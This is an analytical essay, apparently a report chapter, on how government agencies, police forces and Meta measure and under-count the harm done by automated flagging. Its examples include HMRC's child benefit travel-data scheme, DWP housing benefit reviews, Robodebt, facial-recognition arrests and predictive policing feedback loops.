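In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, began stopping child benefit for families who appeared to have moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) follows the scheme from its pilot to its relaunch. The Home Office compared claimants' names with airline passenger records and flagged those who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more. The scheme used data matching rather than machine learning, but a wrong match had the same effect as a wrong score from a machine learning model would have.

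Airlines send these records before departure, so they include people who never boarded. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one family who turned back because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the Irish land border also looked as if they had never returned.

HMRC knew the records were unreliable. In its 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked tax records for signs that a claimant still worked in Britain, and dropped 527 of 4,183 cases. HMRC had only temporary staff for the full rollout and thought the check was too hard for them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. It then opened 23,794 enquiries and stopped payments in all of them.

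| Stage | What the family faced | What HMRC recorded | What it could not say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter saying that payments had stopped | Enquiries opened, calls answered | How many families got a 14-page version with over 70 questions |
| Burden of proof | One month to send evidence of living in the UK | Claims found eligible or ineligible | How much effort the evidence took |
| Suspension | No child benefit until HMRC cleared them | Estimated losses prevented | The average time to restore payments |
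| Appeal | A request for reconsideration, then an appeal | Complaints about all child benefit checks | Complaints about this scheme alone |
| Repair | Backdated payments, and compensation for proven loss or distress | £3,200 paid to 51 claimants | What the other families had lost |

HMRC admitted to wrongly flagging more families as it worked through the cases. In November 2025 it told MPs that 3,673 families, or 15%, had turned out to be eligible. That figure included only families cleared by the end of October, so using it as an error rate would treat every unfinished case as a correct flag. The share soon reached 63%, according to The Detail's *63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud crackdown*. By April 2026 the National Audit Office had counted 14,156 wrongly flagged families, or 59%.

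HMRC's count of correct flags also has a weakness, because if a family did not reply, HMRC ended the claim and counted it as ineligible. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that by January 2026 HMRC had found 1,109 claimants non-compliant and assumed that another 5,600 had left the country because they had not answered letters or calls. By April it had counted 9,010 claims as ineligible. If those included all 5,600, about 62% of the flags it counted as correct were based on a failure to reply. That is reasonable evidence, since someone who has emigrated may never see the letter. But a parent who was ill or could not cope with the form might not reply either, and HMRC would still have counted the flag as correct.

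HMRC also took the pilot's hit rate as support for stopping payments immediately. It had found 61% of the families it contacted in the pilot ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks. But even in the pilot, it stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families. Including the cases that the tax check removed, the hit rate fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the rollout. HMRC attributes the fall to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone after problems emerged. If HMRC is right, some of the families it cleared were ineligible, and the true share of wrong flags was below 59%.

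HMRC had finished 76% of the eligible families' enquiries by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, so roughly 1,000 families were still waiting in the new year. It has no figure for the money it withheld. If each of the 14,156 families had one child and went six weeks without payment, HMRC would have withheld roughly £2.3 million from people entitled to it, at the 2026–27 rate of £27.05 a week. It compensated fewer than one in 250 of the families it had cleared, giving those it paid an average of £63 each, and pointed to the low compensation as a sign that claimants' experience had not been so bad.

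MPs called HMRC's decision to drop the tax check "cavalier", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it restored the check, asked for less evidence, and gave people at least a month to reply before stopping payments. A wrong flag now does much less harm than it did in 2025, but the hit rate does not measure this improvement.

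### Housing benefit: a hit rate and its burden

Silence can also count as success in reviews of housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores every claim for the chance that the claimant's circumstances have changed, and local councils review those with the highest scores. DWP's *A9/2020* (2020) reports that in a 2019 pilot with 16 councils, 64% of high-risk reviews led to a change in benefit, compared with 22% of medium-risk ones. Because of this result, DWP funded up to 200,000 reviews over six months.

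After three years of use, only about one review in three was finding a wrong payment, according to data Big Brother Watch obtained from DWP. The group's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) estimates that the needless reviews cost £4.4 million. If 200,000 reviews found nothing wrong and one in three found a wrong payment, councils carried out about 300,000 in all. The table compares the results of these reviews with what DWP could have expected from the same number, based on the pilot.

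| 300,000 reviews | At the pilot's hit rate | At the achieved hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 64% | 33% |
| Reviews that found a change | 192,000 | 100,000 |
| Reviews that found nothing | 108,000 | 200,000 |
| Needless reviews per change found | 0.56 | 2 |
| Cost per change found, at £21.43 a review | £33 | £64 |

The hit rate roughly halved, but the number of people needlessly investigated for each change found rose by a factor of 3.6. That number is (1 − hit rate) ÷ hit rate, so it rises faster than the hit rate falls. The £21.43 covers 57 minutes of council work, including some debt collection and appeals, but not the claimant's time. If each person spent an hour finding documents, the needless reviews would have taken another 200,000 hours.

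The model may still have been working despite the fall, since one in three is better than the pilot's result for medium-risk claims. Councils may also have corrected the easiest errors in the first year and found fewer when they reviewed the same claims again. DWP acknowledges that its risk score ignores a council's recent reviews.

The figures also depend on what councils count as a result. If a claimant does not respond and the council ends the claim, the council may record a successful review, according to *Appendix A* from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). DWP's accuracy indicator for councils divides the benefit reductions they achieve by the reductions DWP expected. The indicator leaves out increases, which DWP says are much smaller in number and value and would complicate the measure. A council that wrongly ends a claim therefore improves its score by the full value of the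 benefit.

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Waltham Forest (24 005 267)* (2024) describes one such claim. The council asked a woman the ombudsman calls Mrs C to complete an online form in May 2022. She did not, so it suspended her housing benefit in June and ended it in July. Her daughter disputed the decision in October, and in December the council restored the benefit and paid Mrs C's landlord about £5,000. But it treated the review as complete from the day it had ended the claim, and selected Mrs C again the following August. The daughter said the suspension had contributed to rent arrears that were a factor in her mother's eviction. The ombudsman found no fault, because the council had followed the rules, sent a reminder and offered a right of appeal.

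Claimants may not learn why a council chose them. The ombudsman described the selection as random, although DWP's guidance tells councils to work from the risk scores. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* tells claimants that being selected does not mean the council suspects them, but that the council will suspend their claim if they do not finish the review within a month. At DWP's request, the council is reviewing only pension-age claims in 2026–27.

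### Debts that people had to disprove

Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS, which compared claimants' records with employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire if the two did not match. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. If no answer came in time, MiDAS recorded fraud, and the agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. It could collect the debt from wages and tax refunds.

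The agency's income from penalties grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in just over a year, so by that measure MiDAS was a success. The state later reviewed the fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that MiDAS had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. Some of the people cleared may still have been overpaid by mistake, but they had not committed fraud. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state, which then agreed to a $20 million settlement.

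Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and created debts through faulty arithmetic. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the government took annual income from tax records and divided it by 26. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, the calculation counted them as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight they had been out of work. To avoid the debt, they had to find payslips that could be years old.

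The government had judged Robodebt by its projected savings of about A$4.8 billion. The Royal Commission that investigated it reported in 2023 that the scheme had saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The judge approved A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

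The Dutch tax authority reclaimed childcare benefit from parents it suspected of fraud. It often demanded a whole year's benefit because of a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, leaving families with debts of tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 called this an "unprecedented injustice". It found that the authority's anti-fraud work had been expected to pay for itself from the money recovered. The authority had also used a risk model in which one factor was whether an applicant was Dutch, and the data protection regulator ruled this unlawful. The government resigned in January 2021. The authority had no reliable list of the people it had harmed, so parents had to come forward. By 2025 officials had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims.

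### Arrests after a face match

A wrong match in a facial recognition search can put someone in jail before anyone checks it. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, reported that he had bought a stolen car in a parking lot. Investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through the software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match, according to *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (Lancaster, 2026). As with the British searches, that score does not mean an 85% chance that the police have the right person. Richardson lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He said he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

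The same sheriff's office ran the search that led to Robert Dillon's arrest over an attempt to lure a child. Dillon, who lived 300 miles away, is suing the sheriff's office and the Jacksonville Beach police, according to Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest* (2026).

A third man, a 38-year-old father whom reporters call Nick, lost $45,000 after officers in Jacksonville wrongly arrested him, and a court separated him from his daughter. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that a police report containing the accusation still existed although a judge had ordered its removal. The deputy who arrested him is not on a list of officers considered unreliable, according to *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026).

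These cases involve failures of police work as well as software. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) blames officers for treating possible matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, instead of as leads. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025), published by a digital rights group that wants the technology banned, cites a Washington Post investigation that found officers elsewhere had also arrested the top match without investigating first. In both accounts, police did not follow an existing rule that a match is only a lead.

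Nobody knows how often this happens. When the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, sued over Dillon's arrest, it had identified at least 15 wrongful arrests since 2019. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, counts at least seven confirmed misidentifications. These counts are minimums because a case becomes public only if the person learns that police used the software and someone reports it. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches and the number of arrests that followed.

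The New York police's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 facial recognition analyses in 2025, and about a third had no supervisor's review. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), a vendor's summary of news reports from November 2026, adds that the city's Department of Investigation made 17 recommendations. Staff had also broken police department policy by using photos of well-known people as stand-ins in searches. The summary does not identify anyone harmed by these searches. Missing reviews are a warning sign, but measuring harm would require a record of what happened to the people matched.

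### Why successful appeals are a poor estimate of error

Operators often cite a low number of successful appeals as evidence that their decisions are sound, while critics cite the high share of appeals that succeed. Both figures can be accurate and still be far from the true error rate. Suppose an agency stops 1,000 people's benefits and is wrong about 400 of them. If 5% of those 400 people appeal, and 1% of the other 600 do, the agency receives 26 appeals. If all the appeals are decided correctly, 20 succeed, which is 2% of the agency's decisions and 77% of the appeals, while the true error rate is 40%.

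| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits stopped | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Successful appeals | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The true error rate is 40%, but the agency can say that people successfully challenged only 1.6% of its decisions, and its critics can say that 62% of appeals succeeded. We couldn't work out the true rate from either figure without also knowing how likely people in each group were to appeal and win.

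People who appeal have received the letter, understood it and met the deadline, and many have someone to help them. Mrs C did nothing about her housing benefit until her daughter stepped in. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Croydon (23 019 945)* describes another claimant, whose council found that it owed her £2,224 after the ombudsman made enquiries. She had not asked for a review or an appeal, so a count of appeals would have missed the error.

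Some people cannot use the appeal system. Cornerstone Barristers' *Local authority agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit* (2024) describes a single mother of three whose council ended her benefit in 2021 because she had not supplied information. She built up more than £20,000 in rent arrears. By the time a lawyer took her case, she could only ask the council to correct an official error and, if it refused, go to court. The council conceded and paid over £19,000. Her lawyer suspects that DWP's risk score triggered the review but has not proved it.

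Winning an appeal may not change anything for others. From 2017, Australian tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaged income could not prove a Robodebt debt. The government accepted those rulings without publicising them and kept using the method on everyone else for more than two years. Appeal figures, including those for wrongly closed online accounts, also leave out people who never appealed. Michigan's 85% error rate is much better evidence of error than any appeal figure, because the state reviewed the findings whether or not people had challenged them.

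### The operators' case for checking

Operators can answer that failing to check also does harm. HMRC estimates that it overpaid £270 million in child benefit in 2024–25, or 2% of its spending on the benefit, mostly because claimants had not reported changes. HMRC can go years without contact with a family, and money paid to someone who has moved abroad may be hard to recover. The National Audit Office criticised the rollout but said that HMRC should not be deterred from using data in new ways. DWP, which spends £290.8 billion a year on benefits, says its reviews of 1.15 million Universal Credit claims saved £581 million, about £505 per claim.

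HMRC also considered asking everyone to confirm their eligibility from time to time. That would have meant contacting 6.9 million families, and HMRC wrongly flagged only 14,156, about 0.2% of them. This is a strong argument for targeting, but HMRC had assumed that eligible families would face only a small administrative burden. Sending every family a short form might have done less harm than causing a few to lose income immediately.

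Police have a similar argument. In Dillon's case they were looking for someone who had tried to lure a child, and a correct match might have protected other children. But the real suspect remained free while police pursued Dillon, so wrongful arrests should be counted as harming victims as well as the people arrested.

### Harms an operator could count

The simplest measure to add is time to correction, which runs from the day a payment stops or police detain someone to the day the payment resumes or the person goes free. HMRC said it could not calculate an average because it opens and closes cases continuously, but the calculation needs only two dates for each case. An operator should publish the median and the time for the slowest tenth of cases, since the average can look good even when some families wait for months. DWP did not record how long it took to contact claimants for its Universal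 Credit reviews, according to a 2023 reply from the department cited in *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*, a page by the child poverty charity CPAG.

The money wrongly withheld is the weekly payment multiplied by the number of weeks it was missing, added up over everyone later cleared. Councils already send the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) much of what it needs to calculate this for housing benefit, including the dates of each review and the weekly award before and after. But the fields DWP says it monitors do not include whether a council later restored a claim it had ended. If DWP added that field, it could subtract mistaken terminations from a council's score.

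Both measures include only mistakes that the operator has admitted, so an agency that refused to correct anything would report no delays and no money wrongly withheld. Agencies therefore also need independent reviewers to re-examine a random sample of closed cases, including those where the person never replied or appealed. A sample of 400 would give the error rate to within about five percentage points. Reviewing that many would cost less than £9,000 at DWP's price for a housing benefit review, plus the cost of tracing people who had not replied.

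Like the DWP caseworkers who check requests for advances, auditors should not know which cases the system flagged, because the flag might sway their judgement. For facial recognition, auditors could draw a random sample of searches and trace each person police pursued. They could record whether officers questioned, arrested or charged the person, how many days the person spent in custody, and whether police removed the accusation from their records.

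## How a target changes behaviour: police stops and crime prediction

What an operator counts affects how its staff behave, especially if their pay, promotion or funding depends on the figure. If a police unit gets credit for hits and nobody records the people it wrongly accuses, its recorded results can improve even as it treats the public worse.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but the same could happen to arrest figures. Suppose police units that make many arrests also tend to reduce crime. If chiefs then set arrest targets, units can meet them with easy arrests that don't reduce crime, and the link between arrests and lower crime disappears.

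Later in the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more officials rely on a social statistic for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. Officers can corrupt the statistic by leaving failed searches off the record, or distort policing by searching different people to raise their numbers. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. It is more absolute than the originals, which describe tendencies.

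### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why this happens using a model of an employer and a worker with several tasks. In a simple version with two tasks, the worker puts effort t₁ into one and t₂ into the other. The employer sees only a noisy measure of each and pays a fixed wage plus α₁ per unit of measured output on the first task and α₂ on the second. If the worker's cost C depends only on total effort, the worker chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

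α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

Moving an hour from the second task to the first is no harder for the worker and changes their expected pay by α₁ − α₂. If the employer cannot measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and any reward for the first task leads the worker to put all their effort there.

Suppose a police unit has 40 hours a week to work through leads, one in five of which is right. Pursuing a lead takes an hour and means confronting someone. The unit can first spend an hour checking each lead, which eliminates half of the wrong ones and none of the right ones.

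| | Pursues every lead at once | Checks each lead first |
|---|---|---|
| Leads handled | 40 | 25 |
| Hits | 8 | 5 |
| False accusations | 32 | 10 |
| Score at 1 point per hit | 8 | 5 |
| Score if each false accusation also costs 0.2 points | 1.6 | 3 |

If the force counts only hits, skipping the checks looks 60% more productive. Skipping them produces three extra hits but also 22 extra false accusations, so checking is better if a false accusation is at least one seventh as bad as a missed hit. The unit can cause this harm without malice or even awareness, because its records show only the hits.

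A penalty works only if the force learns about its mistakes. If one wrongly accused person in ten complains and each complaint loses a unit 0.2 points, the hasty unit still scores higher, about 7.4 to 4.8. Raising the penalty to 2 points would restore the right incentive on average, but a careful unit that got three complaints in a week by chance would score −1. In the model, people dislike such risk and employers have to pay them to bear it. So the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the same time. The best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, provided people will do some of the work without one.

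Another remedy in the model is to give tasks that are easy to measure to some staff and the rest to others. In a flagging system, people who gain nothing from hits would check the flags.

### Evidence that targets change behaviour

Direct evidence must link the target to what someone did. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve a performance rating. *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013) provides similar evidence about New York's police. A federal judge heard testimony and secret recordings from officers, and found that commanders had pressed for more stops without checking whether they were lawful. This is good evidence of pressure and its effects, though it can't show how many of the stops would have happened anyway.

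The British police chiefs who lowered their face-matching threshold are an intermediate case. The drop in leads influenced their decision, but it did not necessarily change how any officer treated a suspect. The effect of New York's ShotSpotter contract is only inferred from its formula, which rewarded extra alerts, and from figures that moved as one would expect.

### Hit rates as a test of bias

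New York's police recorded over five million stops from 2002 to 2013, including 685,724 in the peak year of 2011, according to a briefing by NYCLU (2019), the New York branch of the American Civil Liberties Union. From 2003 to 2013, they made 593 stops for every gun they recovered.

Researchers have used hit rates to test whether police stops and searches are biased. The economist Gary Becker reasoned that if officers apply the same standard to everyone, searches should find weapons equally often in each group. A lower hit rate for Black people would suggest that officers search them on weaker evidence. The test's advantage is that researchers do not need to know what the officers saw.

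*Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) shows how a test for bias that compares hit rates, the share of searches that find a weapon, can go wrong. Suppose some white pedestrians have a 1% chance of carrying a weapon and others 75%, while some Black pedestrians have a 1% chance and others 50%. If officers search everyone with at least a 10% chance, their hit rates will be 75% for white people and 50% for Black people. The test would indicate bias against Black people even though officers applied the same threshold to everyone.

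Equal hit rates can also hide bias. Suppose officers search a white person only if that person has a 40% chance of carrying a weapon. They search 70 Black people with a 60% chance and another 40 with a 5% chance, and find 42 + 2 = 44 weapons in 110 searches. The hit rate is 40% for both groups, but officers searched 40 Black people on evidence they would have considered too weak for a white person.

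In both examples, the hit rate is an average over everyone searched, while bias concerns how little evidence officers need before they search someone. The threshold test is meant to estimate that minimum. It assumes that officers judge each person's chance of carrying a weapon and search if it exceeds a threshold, which may differ by race and precinct. The share of people searched and the hit rate both depend on the threshold and on how risk varies within the group. A statistical model is then used to estimate the thresholds and risk distributions that best explain both figures across all precincts.

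Pierson and colleagues applied the test to New York stops from 2008 to 2012. For stops on suspicion of carrying a weapon, the estimated threshold was about 6% for white people, 2% for Hispanic people and 1% for Black people. These estimates changed little when the researchers varied their assumption about how many white people officers encountered.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) applied the threshold test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. It found signs of discrimination against Black and Hispanic drivers, but also that the simple hit-rate test may have wrongly suggested that Raleigh police discriminated against white drivers. The threshold test can also indicate discrimination where there is none if search policies vary within a department.

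### Half the weapons from 6% of the stops

Police could also use estimates of risk to decide which stops to make. In *Precinct or Prejudice?*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) trained a model on about 300,000 stops in New York for suspected weapon possession from 2009 and 2010. The model used only information officers would have had before the stop, such as the place, the time and the reason for suspicion. They then estimated the chance of finding a weapon in each of 288,158 stops from 2011 and 2012. The chance was 1% or less in 43% of these stops.

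They also ranked the stops from most to least promising and calculated how many weapons police would have found by making only the highest-ranked ones.

| Stops, most promising first | Share of all weapons found | Weapons per stop, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| First 6% | 50% | 8.3 times |
| Next 52% | 40% | 0.8 times |
| Last 42% | 10% | 0.2 times |

Police could have found half the weapons with about 17,000 stops, but finding the other half took about 271,000. A simple scoring rule with three criteria that officers could apply without a computer would have found most of the weapons with 8% of the stops. The stops unlikely to find a weapon disproportionately involved Black and Hispanic people, so dropping them would also have reduced the racial disparity. Part of the disparity arose because police needed less evidence to stop anyone in high-crime areas, especially public housing.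 But even after the researchers adjusted for location, officers stopped Black and Hispanic people on weaker evidence than similar white people.

If police made only the most promising stops, they would miss the other half of the weapons. Most of the weapons were knives, and only about 10% were guns. Defenders of the stops could argue that fear of a search deters people from carrying weapons, in which case a low hit rate might be a sign of success. Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick and colleagues, in *Identifying and Measuring Excessive and Discriminatory Policing*, weighed the harms of stops against their benefits in New York and Nashville and concluded that stops there had not achieved their stated safety goals.

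A police force could raise its hit rate without stopping fewer people. Suppose officers make 1,000 stops and find 30 weapons.

| | Stops made | Stops recorded | Weapons found | Published hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the target | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Officers make only the most promising 6% | 60 | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Officers leave 880 fruitless stops off the record | 1,000 | 120 | 30 | 25% |

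The last two rows have the same published hit rate, but in one 940 people avoid a stop and in the other nobody does. To tell them apart, the force would need an independent count of stops, for example from body cameras or a survey of residents. Unrecorded stops are a realistic risk, since Goel and colleagues say there may already have been many.

New York police made far fewer stops after the court case. They recorded 11,629 in 2017, 98% fewer than in 2011 (NYCLU, 2019). If officers had become less willing to fill in forms, the true fall would be smaller.

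### How patrols feed the next forecast

Crime prediction software can raise its own apparent hit rate if police find more crime wherever it sends them. PredPol, a widely used American product later renamed Geolitica, divided a city into boxes of about 500 by 500 feet and forecast the risk of crime in each box for every shift. It assumed that each crime temporarily raised the risk of more crime nearby, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. Officers patrolled the boxes with the highest risk, and any new crime reports became data for later forecasts.

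In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes in Oakland, California. Health surveys suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police had recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in some largely poor, non-white neighbourhoods than elsewhere. The algorithm would have sent police back to those neighbourhoods, targeting Black people at about twice the rate of white people.

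The researchers then simulated what would happen if officers discovered 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As those crimes entered the data, the algorithm predicted a growing share of crime in the places it was already targeting. The researchers suggested that officers under pressure to be productive might look for extra arrests, but they assumed the 20% rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows only what such an incentive could do. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, points out that the study did not use any predictions PredPol had made for police.

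In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved that a feedback loop can arise even if officers record crime accurately. In their model, an urn contains red balls for one neighbourhood and black balls for another. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

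Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in neighbourhood A and an 11% chance in B. With equal patrols, B would account for 52% of the discoveries. But if B already gets 60% of the patrols, it accounts for 62% of the discoveries, and if patrols are assigned according to discoveries, B then gets even more of them. In the long run, the police go only to B. If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the split of patrols settles at a random level, influenced by how many crimes were on record in each neighbourhood at the start.

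Reports from residents weaken the loop because they do not depend on where police patrol. In a simulation based on two Oakland neighbourhoods, the busier one should have received 57% of patrols, but the model sent it 100% when it used only crimes that police discovered. If reports and discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives about 60%. This assumes that residents of both neighbourhoods report crime at its true rate, which is doubtful if some of them distrust the police.

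The paper also offers a correction. If police spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, they should discard 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. If both neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, and police discover 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, each neighbourhood would then add 9 to the data.

### What happened in the field

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) looked for such effects in a field experiment in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, PredPol's algorithm and a police analyst each drew up a map of 20 boxes to patrol, and officers received one of the two at random without knowing which. The ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between days using the algorithm's map and days using the analyst's, either across the divisions or inside the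 boxes.

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, from 169 to 326 after an adjustment for the number of days. Arrests of Black and Latino people rose from 149 to 294, and those of white people from 20 to 32. The researchers attribute the increase to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes, because arrests per crime were unchanged or lower. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise significantly, so police seem mainly to have made arrests in different places.

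This trial is better evidence about real policing than a simulation, but its scope is narrower. Both studies may be right, because the trial's algorithm used burglaries and car crimes, which victims usually report, whereas Lum and Isaac used drug crimes, which police mostly discover. The trial compared the algorithm with human analysts, so it could not detect a bias that they shared, and it did not count stops that ended without an arrest. So few white people were arrested in the boxes that it could also have missed a moderate difference. Brantingham and Mohler had an interest in the result because they had helped to develop PredPol.

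*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied an unnamed American jurisdiction of over a million people that changed PredPol's settings in November 2019. The software kept calculating the boxes on the map where the old settings would have sent patrols, so Jabri could compare boxes that police received with similar ones they no longer received. Sending police the boxes reduced serious crime there by nearly 30%, though the margin of error runs from almost no reduction to about 60%. Jabri found weaker evidence that traffic incidents rose. Arrests for serious violence fell among white people but not among Black people.

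These results suggest that whether the software sends police back to the same places depends on the type of crime. If patrols deter burglary, fewer burglaries enter the data and the software will send police elsewhere. But if patrols lead to more traffic stops and the software is trained on them, it will send police back. This jurisdiction's forecasts left out traffic incidents but included calls about gunshots, which rose where police patrolled. Jabri found effects that could produce a feedback loop, but did not observe the loop itself.

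An experiment in Pittsburgh in 2017 and 2018 tested a different style of patrol, in which officers had instructions to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, report that serious violent crime was 25% lower in predicted hot spots that police patrolled than in similar ones they did not target, a difference of 24 crimes. The researchers found no sign of excessive arrests of minorities, but they warn that aggressive patrols could do substantial harm. They also measured how widely patrols were spread across the city, so a high count of predicted crimes was not their only goal. For places with long-standing violence, the most accurate forecast was the average number of crimes over the previous 12 months.

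### Predictions that nobody acted on

Predictions are hard to check when police act on them, because if no crime occurs, either the prediction was wrong or the patrol prevented the crime. Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, unintentionally avoided this problem by rarely using the Geolitica software they had paid for. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions for places that police had not visited with the crimes later reported there.

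The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) found that fewer than 100 of the software's predictions for one small city matched a reported crime of the right type, place and time. The hit rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. But the city had only 336 reported crimes of the predicted types, so with the same number of predictions, even software that anticipated each crime once would have had a hit rate of 1.4%. Recall, the share of crimes anticipated, is more informative here. The software anticipated 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%, and made almost 700 predictions for each crime it anticipated. Few police forces could visit 700 places to be present for one crime. The test covers only one city and only reported crimes.

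The Markup had earlier compared predictions with arrests in 11 police departments. Arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. This suggests that many departments were not acting on the predictions. If so, a feedback loop was unlikely to start.

Geolitica announced in 2023 that it would close at the end of the year. SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product, but said it had not bought the code for the prediction model. So Plainfield's results do not show how accurate the replacement is.

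*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) questions whether accuracy is the right test of a predictive system. It argues that agencies should judge a system by what changes when staff use it, compared with what staff would otherwise have done. A police force could do this by randomly assigning patrol maps, as Los Angeles did, and recording stops and complaints as well as crimes and arrests.

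## How platforms measure content moderation

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed the aim of its content moderation. For years it had tried to catch more of the posts that broke its rules. Now it also wanted to remove fewer posts that followed them, and it accepted that it would act on fewer posts overall. Meta regularly publishes moderation figures, so outsiders can see which ones changed when the aim did. They have more difficulty telling whether users were better off, because Meta writes the rules, applies them and judges whether it applied them correctly.

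### Four measures and their weak points

| Measure | How Meta calculates it | How it can improve without helping users |
|---|---|---|
| Content actioned | Number of posts, photos, videos and comments it acts on, mostly by removing them | Spammers post millions of copies of one link |
| Proactive rate | Content it acted on before any user reported it ÷ all content it acted on | Users stop reporting |
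| Prevalence | Views of violating content ÷ all views | Meta permits something it used to prohibit |
| Enforcement precision | Correct removals ÷ all removals | Meta removes only the most obvious violations |

Meta warns against treating the first measure as a sign of effectiveness. Its *Content actioned* (2024) gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts containing the same malicious link. Removing them adds 10 million to the count, even though the spam was easy to detect and few people may have seen it. The count also depends on how Meta divides up a post. Removing a Facebook post with four photos counts as five pieces of content, but removing the same post from Instagram counts as one.

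Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% when the company began publishing it to over 97% in 2021. Facebook (2021) conceded that the rate did not show what the company was missing. The rate can rise because a platform misses more. If a platform removes 900 posts on its own and 100 after users report them, its proactive rate is 90%. If users stop reporting half of those 100, then 50 violating posts stay up and the rate rises to about 95% (900 ÷ 950).

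A change of method can have the same effect. Until 2023, when a user reported a post, Meta also counted the comments under it as reported. After it stopped, the proactive rate rose for several types of violation, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024). Meta still uses the measure, and announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

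Prevalence comes closer to what users experience, and Facebook called it its most important measure. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) explains that the company samples content views and has reviewers label each one as violating or not. A prevalence of 0.20% means that 20 of every 10,000 views were of violating content. Because the sample includes posts that nobody had flagged, it shows what the system missed, something few police forces or welfare agencies can measure.

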